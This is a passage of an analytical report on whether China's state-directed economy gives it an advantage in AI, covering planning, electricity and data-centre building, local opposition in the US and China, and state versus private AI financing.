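# Does state direction give China an advantage in AI, and how far does the Communist Party's need for control limit it?

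## Is China a command economy, and what would an advantage in AI mean?

China and the United States build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), under very different governments. Many people think China's system gives it an advantage, because AI needs power plants, data centres and enormous investment, and a state that can order these should move faster than one that must first satisfy courts, voters and shareholders. Others reply that the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), which controls the government, courts and army, must keep any firm, official or army faction from growing too strong and must avoid anger over lost jobs, and that both needs slow AI down. It is easy to overstate either argument by picturing China as a command economy, which it no longer is.

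### What the state decides and what it leaves to firms

In a command economy the state, rather than prices and private owners, decides what factories make and where investment goes. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, dates China's command economy from 1949 to 1976. After 1978 the leadership dismantled central planning. Village enterprises, foreign investors and private housing then drove growth, and China became the world's top exporter without a unified industrial strategy. The state rebuilt its power to steer the economy only in the 2000s. In 2003 it created the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), now the main economic planning agency, and in 2006 it launched 16 "megaprojects" in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear power. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, has tightened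 state control considerably. The current system is better described as state direction, in which the state uses plans, targets, finance, permits and pressure to steer an economy of largely competing firms.

The five-year plan shows the difference. EUCLERA's English text of the current plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 20 headline indicators, of which only eight are binding. Those eight cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, the share of non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. Growth, research spending and the digital economy's share of output (12.5% by 2030) are "anticipatory", and no headline indicator concerns AI. Officials must divide up and assign responsibility for the binding indicators, while for industrial development they are to create a favourable policy and legal environment. Beijing therefore orders energy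 capacity but encourages an AI industry, and saying that China has "decided" to lead in AI can obscure that distinction.

But the state has strong tools to back its encouragement. It owns urban land, and local governments sell the right to use it. State companies run the grid. State banks dominate lending, and the central bank offers them cheap funds for purposes it favours. Under procurement rules, government buyers give preference to "secure and controllable" products, which in practice favours domestic suppliers. DiPippo and colleagues count 18 such instruments. They find that since about 2022, as local budgets tightened, the state has moved from paying for what it wants towards requiring it, so firms and banks bear more of the cost.

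Most of China's AI comes from private companies. According to the RAND account, Beijing intends to keep upstream, capital-heavy and security-sensitive sectors for state-owned companies and leave fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms that it steers from outside. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba choose their own model designs and compete for customers so hard that officials worry about it. Yang and Zhang note in *Why China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins* that the government has at times stepped in to curb "excessive competition" in its most dynamic industries. This problem would not arise in a command economy, where planners set output and prices themselves.

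DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the same mixture. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, calls five-year plans an obvious holdover from the Stalinist era, but says this one gives leading companies more say over which technical routes to pursue with state research money. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks the plans long ago became "high-level guidance".

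Some evidence points towards a command economy. In March 2026 the legislature put the planning system into law (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). *National Development Planning Law* (2026) interprets the statute as taking discretion away from ministries and local governments and putting it under central control. The plan's principles give the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources, but also uphold Party leadership "in all areas and at all stages" of development. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether Beijing is empowering markets or just using them as instruments. Even if it is just using them, China is not a command economy, because private owners make most of the decisions about AI, though they know that the state can overrule them.

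### How a national target becomes a local project

Authority starts with the Party's Central Committee, which issues recommendations for each plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into a detailed text, and the legislature approves it. The State Council also proposes any midway changes, which the Central Committee must approve before the legislature's standing committee examines them. Since 2023, a Party commission has also overseen the ministries that deal with science and technology.

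The NDRC coordinates planning by aligning the development plans that provinces submit with the national one, and provinces in turn guide cities and counties. But the provincial branches of the planning system answer mainly to provincial governments, not to the NDRC. Promotion ties local officials to Beijing, and it still depends mostly on visible economic growth. A separate agency oversees state-owned companies and manages the state's shareholdings in them. These companies get easier access to credit and procurement in return for following its priorities. The Party influences private firms through regulators, Party cells inside the company, small state shareholdings known as "golden shares", and official titles such as "Little Giant" that help firms get support.

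Data centres are a good example of the whole chain at work. In 2022 the NDRC launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from the rich coast to inland provinces with spare energy, through eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. One of these provinces is Guizhou, which is poor and mountainous but has cheap hydroelectric power. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Gui'an, a development zone in Guizhou, now has more than 26 major data centres. The local power bureau built five substations and 130 dedicated lines for them, and companies such as Huawei and Tencent take part. The five-year plan helps projects of this kind by committing officials to approve the major projects it lists more quickly and to give them priority for land and funding.

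The central government directed compute vouchers more loosely. (Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.) The NDRC encouraged the idea in December 2023, and cities then designed their own schemes, which typically pay 30 to 60% of what a firm spends on renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, which wanted to outbid other cities, has offered up to $1.1 million. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes the same pattern of national initiatives supported by local incentives.

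Yang and Zhang offer one of two competing descriptions of this system, calling it a "state-orchestrated platform". They compare the state to Apple or Nvidia because it sets the direction, opens zones for experiments, arranges standards and procurement, and lets firms compete on the platform. In their account, whether any one firm makes money matters less than whether the whole industry gets cheaper and better. Their model case is solar panels, where many Chinese firms are struggling but China has more than 80% of the world's supply chain.

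American Affairs emphasises competition between governments instead. Beijing names a priority, and provinces and cities race to deliver something visible before their leaders' terms end. This explains the vouchers better than the platform does, and it also explains the waste. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The essay is less consistent about how much Beijing controls. At one point it says central planning "forces" inland provinces to specialise in data centres, and at another it says the provinces find their roles without instructions because their resources leave them few other choices. Probably both happened, with Beijing choosing hubs in places that already had natural advantages. The two descriptions are largely compatible, but one suggests that the likely failure is unprofitable firms and the other that it is duplicated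 local projects.

### Three things a country could lead in

"Ahead in AI" can mean at least three things. A country might have the best frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), the most compute, or the widest diffusion, which is the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, public services and households. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that America leads clearly on frontier models, by several months or more, while Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

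A political system can easily help with one of these and hurt another. Price wars help diffusion, because cheap models, many of them free to download, spread quickly. But they hurt the frontier by leaving companies little profit to spend on training the next model. Compute needs both electricity and chips, and a government can order substations but not a breakthrough in chipmaking. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking research, but can do a lot to keep existing data centres from standing idle.

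A state that sets adoption targets seems well placed to spread AI, but China has been slow to take up earlier information technologies. The AI+ plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for 70% adoption in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ding's older essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, distinguished inventing technologies from spreading them and found China weak at spreading them, partly because of this slow uptake and regulatory obstacles. Some of that weakness persists. Schaefer cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. She blames the years in which Chinese state companies and agencies kept their computing on their own premises. State ownership makes adoption easy to order, but in this case it also slowed the spread of the shared computing that adoption relies on.

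American policy is also uneven, regulating software lightly but making physical construction slow. The Chinese government registers and reviews algorithms but builds infrastructure fast. From this difference alone, one would expect the United States to do better at models and China at power and buildings.

How much each lead is worth depends on what AI turns out to be. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that wide adoption and integration with industry will matter more. Yang and Zhang think the United States may well keep its lead if the value lies in artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost any mental task), but could lose if it lies in cheap deployment. The three leads also affect one another, since more compute allows better models, and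 widespread use brings in revenue and data for the next round of models.

### The argument for a Chinese advantage

Cheng Shi is chief economist at the international arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. He made the case with a colleague, Xu Jie, in Yicai's *China Has Advantages in Energy, Talent, and System in AI Era* (2026), and China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* contains further passages in translation. As a chain of premises, it runs like this:

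1. Each technological era rewards the country whose institutions suit it. Steam suited Britain's capital markets and property rights, and electricity suited America's research and corporations. AI will suit a "highly organised innovation system".
2. AI needs cheap, stable and expandable electricity. China has it, thanks to long-term state planning. In 2024 the country installed 61% of the world's new solar capacity and 69% of its new wind capacity, at costs of about three US cents per kilowatt-hour.
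3. The state can turn that electricity into compute, because it can build long-distance power lines, data-centre clusters and a national computing network in a short time.
4. AI needs engineers and a large market in which to try things out. China produces more graduates in science and engineering than the next two countries combined (on 2020 figures), and it has the world's largest population of mobile internet users.
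5. AI needs heavy investment over many years, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the investor. Markets therefore supply too little money. China's policy banks and state funds can fill the gap with "patient capital".
6. Therefore China has an advantage in AI, and its system of government is a large part of the reason.

Cheng, who works for a state-owned bank, stresses the premise about capital most. His argument also assumes that China can get enough processors to fill the data centres, though he doesn't discuss chips. His premises bear mainly on compute and diffusion. To conclude that China will lead in frontier models, one would also have to assume that whoever has the power, the money and the engineers will end up with the best models.

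### The argument from political control

The opposing case comes from several writers. Its broadest form is that of the Stanford economist Xu Chenggang. In an interview, Xu Chenggang and Wang Tiancheng (2026), in *中国与民主资本主义体系* ("China and the Democratic Capitalist System"), Xu holds that an industrial revolution is never purely a technical matter and rests on a whole social order, which he identifies as democratic capitalism. This is Cheng's premise about institutions with the opposite answer filled in. A narrower form asks only what the Party must do to stay in power. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the competing demands of control and growth have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017, in cycles that follow how strong or weak China believes its technology and economy to be. The narrower argument can take the same form as Cheng's:

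1. The Party puts its own hold on power ahead of growth and technology when they conflict.
2. To keep that hold, it must prevent any firm, official or army faction from becoming strong enough to defy it.
3. Advanced AI gives money, data and influence to the people who build and run it. The Party must therefore restrain the very people it relies on for progress.
4. The Party must also control what citizens read and write, and AI models produce text that no censor has seen in advance. The rules needed to manage this slow developers down.
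5. Without elections, the Party depends on performance legitimacy: people accept its rule because it delivers jobs and rising living standards. If AI destroys jobs quickly, the Party will hold back its use.
6. These restraints cost China more than lawsuits, elections, local opposition and the demands of investors cost the United States.
7. Therefore the Party's need for control reduces China's advantage in AI, or cancels it.

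The premise comparing the two countries is easy to forget, but the conclusion depends on it, because every government slows some things down. The premise about jobs has a parallel outside AI. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, remarks in the DigiChina forum that laying off coal miners is politically hard even where nobody votes.

Both arguments could be right about different things. China might build power plants and data centres faster than any other country while its AI companies stay cautious about growing too powerful. The arguments conflict most over funding and the spread of AI through the economy. Cheng sees state funding as patient capital, while DiPippo and colleagues see a risk that firms will win funds by signalling loyalty to Party priorities, sometimes at the expense of commercial performance. The government can push factories to adopt AI, but it could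 also stop doing so once layoffs begin.

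## Can China build power plants and data centres faster?

Cheng's premise that China has abundant electricity is largely true, but the premise that the state can quickly turn it into compute holds for only some steps in building a data centre. Constructing the building itself takes about as long in the United States. China saves time mainly on the power supply and on not having to win local residents' support.

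### How large the electricity gap is

Yew and Wen (2026), in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times as much as the United States generated. China also plans to add 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, which is more than the European Union's total capacity. The official target behind this figure is 5,400 GW by 2030, up from 3,890 GW in 2025, according to OPIS's *China Maps 2030 Clean Energy Targets, Power Market Reforms*.

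Capacity is the most that power plants can produce at any one moment, while generation is what they actually produce over a period. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity all year would generate 8.76 billion kWh. In 2025, China's plants generated roughly a third of what they could have at full capacity. At that rate, the extra 1,500 GW would generate a little over 4 trillion kWh a year, close to the US total. The real figure will probably be lower, because two-thirds of the planned growth is in renewables, and wind and solar farms produce nothing when the air is still or the sun is down.

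The plan's 1,500 GW is cautious by recent standards, and closer to a minimum than a forecast. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports that China added 543 GW in 2025, and includes a forecast that it will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* notes that China met its previous 2030 target for wind and solar six years early.

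AI needs only a small part of China's electricity. Computing used 196 billion kWh in 2025, or 1.9% of the national total, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a cover story for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Forecasts for 2030 have risen quickly. In mid-2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected data centres to use 479 billion kWh in 2030 (Flowers and Thompson, *Powering China's data centres*). A year later it forecast 774 billion, in *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand*. Even under the higher forecast, data centres would add only about 1% of today's national consumption each year, and national consumption already grows by about 5% a year.

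OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens US leadership in AI, and Elon Musk predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because it generates so much electricity. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it wants Washington to loosen the rules on building power plants. But CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also calls electricity the tightest constraint on expanding American compute.

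National totals are a poor measure of that constraint, though, because most electricity goes to homes, offices and factories, and a data centre can use only what reaches its site. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. If so, it is more useful to compare "speed-to-power", the CSIS paper's term for how soon a new data centre can start drawing electricity.

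### From bare land to a running data centre

State direction saves China time in providing land for data centres, because the local governments that control the supply of building land also want the projects. A city can set aside a development zone, put in roads and power lines, and invite companies. An American developer buys or leases land from private owners, and then depends on local zoning rules to allow a data centre there.

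Chinese officials also have both instructions and career reasons to approve permits for listed projects quickly. In the United States, a town or county can refuse a project that the federal government wants built. But Chinese officials speed up the projects they favour, and other projects don't necessarily get permits as quickly.

Construction itself takes about as long in China as in the United States. A large computing centre in China takes 8 to 24 months to build, according to Zhao and colleagues. An AI data centre in the United States can take less than 18 months, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*.

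Connecting to the grid is slow in both countries. Planning, approving and building a substation in China takes three to five years, so a data centre can be finished long before its power supply. Some local grids are already strained. In Datong, a northern city that grew up around coal mining, computing makes up 26% of the load on the local grid and uses more power than the coal industry. Grid companies also struggle to plan, because some data centres run at 80% of capacity immediately while others stay at 10 to 20% for years.

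American developers face these problems and a shortage of equipment. Flowers and Thompson found in July 2025 that a Chinese buyer waited 48 weeks for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, while an American buyer waited 143 weeks on average. Digital Watch puts the wait for some high-power transformers at up to five years. According to Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026), Wood Mackenzie counts about 600 GW of planned American data centres that still need a source of power and 183 GW that have supply agreements with utilities. The queue for power is long, even though developers will drop many of the projects in it.

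Bringing in power from far away requires a transmission line, which the International Energy Agency estimates takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. A line across several American states usually needs approval in each of them, whereas Beijing can decide a route through several provinces. China also started early. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) describes how, in the early 2000s, it built a national programme for sending electricity from west to east, along with similar ones for gas and water. American grid operators are now trying to catch up. The Texas operator alone plans to spend $33 billion on long-distance lines, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit*.

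### Who pays

The Chinese state has the most influence over how the power supply is financed. *Energy system rejig on AI demand* (Zheng, 2026) reports that officials expect more than 20 trillion yuan ($3 trillion) of investment in energy between 2026 and 2030. State-owned grid companies can build lines before customers arrive, and worry less about whether each line will pay for itself. American utilities generally have to persuade regulators that their customers need a new line before they can charge them for it.

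Companies are expected to pay for most of the computing. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks over the same five years. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes Jiang as saying that computing "relies mainly on enterprise investment" and reports that Jiang saw enormous room for private money. The 4 trillion yuan is therefore mostly an estimate of what firms will spend, not a government budget. "Enterprise" can also mean a state-owned company, so it is hard to know how much of this spending Beijing can order.

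An earlier draft gave the state a larger role. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, relays a Bloomberg report from June that the NDRC was working on a plan worth about 2 trillion yuan to link China's scattered data centres into one network by 2028. Two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the network, government borrowing would help fund it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. The figure announced in July is twice as large, but Beijing may not have doubled its plan, because the draft covered one national network, while the later forecast seems to include spending by firms of all kinds.

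### Moving computing west

The NDRC first proposed its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in March 2020, two years before the launch. Hanso notes that in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, senior provincial officials lead the groups responsible for construction. New data centres in the programme must get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources.

The policy solves an energy problem as well as a computing one. Western and northern China have so many wind and solar farms that the grid cannot always take their output, and operators have to switch some of them off. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) shows that the largest groups of data centres are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. The energy plan published in June 2026 promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data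 centre over its own line. Ma thinks Beijing wants data centres to use the surplus power, and wants to sell more solar panels at home because other countries resent how many China exports.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is the showpiece. It is less than two hours from Beijing by train and cold enough to cool servers with outside air for nearly ten months of the year. Electricity there costs about 0.32 yuan (4.8 US cents) per kWh, according to Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026). One company, Centrin Data, has built 300 megawatts of wind and solar power and a 16-kilometre line to its data centre, with batteries to smooth the supply. Another company, VNET, scouted its data-centre site in 2022, when the area was still desolate, and opened the first part in October 2024. By the autumn of 2026, nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 computing projects in the city's high-tech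 zone, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026).

The city's larger numbers need more caution. People's Daily's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports agreements for 109 projects that would hold more than 7 million server racks. Zhang reports that 720,000 racks have been built, only about a tenth of the number agreed, and that 460,000 are in operation. Both articles appeared in state media and rely on local authorities, who have reason to announce big agreements.

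Officials expect computing in Ulanqab to use 9 billion kWh in 2026, or about 20,000 kWh for each rack in operation. At that rate, 7 million racks would need roughly 140 billion kWh a year. The city's planning commission says the undeveloped wind and solar sites around the zone could supply just over 30 billion. Either companies will not build most of these racks, or Ulanqab will need far more power from elsewhere.

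Ulanqab is also unusually well located. It is 100 minutes from Beijing, so it avoids most of the problems that a data centre in distant Xinjiang or Qinghai would face. Zhao and colleagues quote an executive who says that sending a model's training data from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes move hard drives by road or rail instead. Bandwidth can also cost more than the cheap electricity saves, and chatbots and other services that must respond immediately work badly when the data centre is far away.

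### Who can refuse

Local opposition has become a serious obstacle in the United States. Seven in ten Americans now oppose data centres near their homes, according to a Heatmap Pro poll that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The group's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but that still came to more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in those months.

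Cancellations are a stricter test than delays, which may last only a few months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports, using figures from the firm Relae, that community opposition ended 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year before. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five.

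Governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres in New York, and an order by Texas's governor to pause grid connections while the state carries out an audit. One county in Arkansas has banned data centres until 2031 to protect its water, although nobody had asked to build one there.

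Local opposition doesn't always stop construction. In Saline, Michigan, people voted against a $16 billion data centre, but work began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

Chinese developers meet almost no public opposition. China Money Network (2026), summarising a CNN report from Ulanqab, calls it "notably absent", and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) describes "smooth sailing" for Chinese firms. The absence of protest is weak evidence that people are content, since organising against a project the government wants is risky in China. Some residents surely welcome the jobs and customers that construction brings. But CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) found that the boom was raising questions about water in a drought-prone region, and Lee (2026), in *From potato farms to data centres*, reports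 that data centres are replacing farms and grazing land, raising concern about local livelihoods.

Officials point out that regional rules forbid data centres to cool their servers with groundwater, and VNET says its centre uses only reclaimed water. These assurances may well be accurate, but a farmer who doubts them has few ways to check and cannot vote the officials out.

Farmers in Ulanqab also have little to bargain with. Americans who object to data centres often want specific terms, such as limits on noise and water use, or a guarantee that households won't pay for the new power lines. They have reason to worry about bills, since data centres added at least $15 a month to a typical household's electricity bill in Ohio in the summer of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A town that can refuse a project can demand such terms before it agrees. People living near a Chinese data centre can't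 refuse, so they may suffer harm or expense that isn't included in the price of its computing. Public objections can also expose a bad project early, and China gives up some of that warning to build faster.

### How much of the speed comes from the state

Much of China's advantage in electricity predates its interest in AI. Flowers and Thompson point out that Chinese electricity demand grew by an average of 8% a year over two decades, while American demand barely grew. Chinese grid companies kept building because factories and cities needed more power. American utilities had little reason to expand, and demand from AI then took them by surprise. Any country that had industrialised so fast would probably have a larger, newer grid by now, whatever its system of government.

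The surplus of wind and solar power has a more political origin, as national targets and competition between provinces helped create it. Nobody built the wind and solar farms for AI, but planners sensibly found a use for power that was already going to waste. The surplus supports Cheng's view that state planning gave China cheap electricity, but it is hardly evidence that the state foresaw what AI would need.

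China's equipment industry matters at least as much as its permits. An onshore wind farm takes about two years to develop in China and five in the United States, and Chinese factories can deliver transformers in a third of the time. American companies can gain some of this advantage by buying Chinese equipment. Digital Watch reports that US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. The US government's choices about tariffs and security limit how much equipment these companies can import.

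Provincial rivalry also helps explain how quickly China builds. Ulanqab began trying to attract data centres in 2013, nine years before the national programme. Huawei visited that year, and Apple signed an agreement in 2018. Beijing's later support gave the city a place in a national network and probably brought in more companies, but the city already had a cold climate, wind and an ambitious local government. Local governments are part of the state, so this is still a kind of state direction, but it didn't begin with an order from Beijing.

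State direction makes the clearest difference where others could have blocked a project. It shortens disputes over land, permits and power-line routes, and leaves residents almost no way to stop construction. On the evidence here, this explains less of China's lead than two decades of rising demand and a huge equipment industry do, but its share is growing because opposition to such projects is growing in the United States.

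The United States is the strongest reason to doubt that fast building needs a powerful state. OpenAI and its partners are building a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Works in Progress expects to cost well over $40 billion. Some American companies build their own power plants where the grid is too slow. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American technology companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one. Wood Mackenzie expects the capacity of grid-connected American data centres to nearly quadruple in four years, even allowing for projects that fail. According to China Money Network's summary, the United States already has about ten times as many AI data centres as China.

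Private firms with enough money can therefore build very quickly under a government that gives them few orders, but they may find it harder to keep up the pace. Flowers and Thompson wrote in 2025 that a newly proposed American gas plant was unlikely to run before 2030, and TechSpot notes that data centres with their own gas plants can provoke even more opposition. China has more room to grow, but it hasn't yet had to supply power for AI on the American scale. Judging by places like Datong, its local grids would probably struggle too if the demand came all at once.

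## Does state money for AI buy good results?

Chinese state funding has added computing capacity quickly, but much of the capacity that local governments paid for is idle, and the companies that train China's best models raise most of their money privately. Cheng argues that markets supply too little money for AI and that China's state banks and funds can make up the difference. So far, though, the United States, which relies mainly on private money, has spent several times as much as China.

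### What the two countries spend

*Examining China's AI Financing*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that China's spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It puts American spending at around $800 billion, nearly six times as much. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly expects Chinese cloud companies to spend $140–165 billion a year and six American ones to spend more than $785 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026).

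Other comparisons give different ratios. ChinaTechNews (2026) cites an estimate that private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the United States than in China, but this excludes any Chinese state funding. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups together. However, the figures for the two countries come from datasets with different methods.

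Estimates for China alone also differ. Rhodium's growth figures imply that Chinese companies spent about 460 billion yuan in 2025, while Bank of America had forecast 700 billion for the whole country that year, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Rhodium surveyed 13 large companies, so its total probably misses many of the computing centres that local governments own.

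Price differences also complicate the comparison. Land and construction cost less in China, but Guo (2026) says in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* ("Making 500 AI computing centres useful and profitable") that Chinese buyers pay several times the foreign price for advanced chips.

Public money is also hard to separate from private money. WireScreen (2026), a firm that tracks company ownership, traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that China's national AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek, and that the Trump administration had discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other American labs.

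These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are too small to reverse it. State plans don't close the gap. Trivium China (2026) estimates that the NDRC's draft 2 trillion yuan data-centre network would cost about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies will invest $760 billion in 2026. Even the 4 trillion yuan that the NDRC now forecasts averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026.

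American companies can invest more partly because they earn more from AI. All Chinese models combined bring in about $10.7 billion a year, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026) ("An American think tank does the sums for Chinese AI"), a summary of Rhodium's report. The Chinese revenue is less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending in China, and the two American labs' revenue is about 13% of American spending, so neither country's investment pays for itself yet.

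*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects a shortage of money to limit China more than a shortage of chips in the long run, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). If he is right, state finance could matter a great deal, provided it reaches the companies that need it.

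### How the state pays

Local and national governments invest in AI companies through guidance funds, which are state-backed venture funds for industries the government favours. The funds get their money from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes a study that traced investments from 1,863 of these funds to the companies that received the money, often through several other funds. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but have averaged only 115 a year since then, because the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

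The state's share of venture capital grew anyway, because private investors withdrew. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds supplied 41% of the money in Chinese venture and private equity funds in 2023, up from 30% in 2020. State-owned companies brought the state's total share to 78%.

Most of this support goes to hardware. Since 2023, guidance funds and state investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%, according to Huxiu. The government's direct share is about 30% in AI cloud computing, while private investors supply most of the money for models and applications. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also finds that semiconductors get the heaviest state support.

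Banks also favour hardware, because they can take a data centre as security but not a team of researchers. Companies that can get bank loans pay little interest. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. The state is only part of the reason for the low rates. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that banks have trouble attracting borrowers at more than 3%, and that state-owned companies are taking a growing share of loans because they can bargain for lower rates.

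The specialised AI labs have few assets to borrow against, so they sell shares. Four of the best known (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. This is a lot of "patient capital" (long-term investment), but it comes largely from investors who hope to sell their shares at a higher price.

Tax relief mostly helps companies that already make a profit. Firms that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%, and companies can generally deduct twice what they spend on research from their taxable income. A lab that expects to lose money for years gets little from either.

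Cities also subsidise computing, through grants for building computing centres and vouchers for firms that rent computing power. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports, for example, that Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to companies working with large models. The paper models a market in which one company provides an AI model and two competing firms adapt it for their own products. In this market, computing subsidies leave consumers better off only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Vouchers may therefore become more useful as computing costs fall, though this is a theoretical result, not a measurement of the effects of Chinese vouchers.

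### Why planners might invest badly

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and concerns particular times and places. A factory manager knows which machine is idle and which customer is about to leave. No planning office can collect all of this before it goes out of date. Prices transmit some of it, since a shortage raises the price and gives people a reason to use less and produce more, even if they never learn what caused the shortage.

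If Hayek's argument holds for AI, officials will build data centres with chips that customers don't want, in places too far from users, or for purposes that have since changed. Chinese local governments make many of these decisions, but their knowledge of their areas is only a partial answer to Hayek's argument. They mainly know about land and electricity, and the success of a data centre depends on who will rent its chips.

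The Hungarian economist János Kornai made a different objection, based on the socialist economies of eastern Europe. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects the state to cover its losses with a grant, a tax break or a loan that the bank will never collect, and a hard one if it must close when it can't pay its bills. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid bad investments. If the same holds for AI, local governments will start too many projects without customers, and the failed ones will continue.

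Hayek's argument alone can't explain why a centre keeps losing money for years, because by then its owners know they misjudged demand. How China treats its failed centres is therefore a better test of the soft budget constraint than how many it builds.

### The data-centre boom of 2023 and 2024

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at the government's State Information Centre, had warned that many places were building what suppliers wanted to sell rather than what customers needed, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024).

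By July 2025 the NDRC was reviewing the whole data-centre sector, as Malay Mail (2025) reported from Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, also citing Reuters, reports that many centres were idle or running at 20 to 30% of capacity. State companies and government agencies had bought less computing than the builders expected. Over 18 months, developers and local authorities had scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in 2023. State spending on data centres still rose in 2024, to $3.4 billion.

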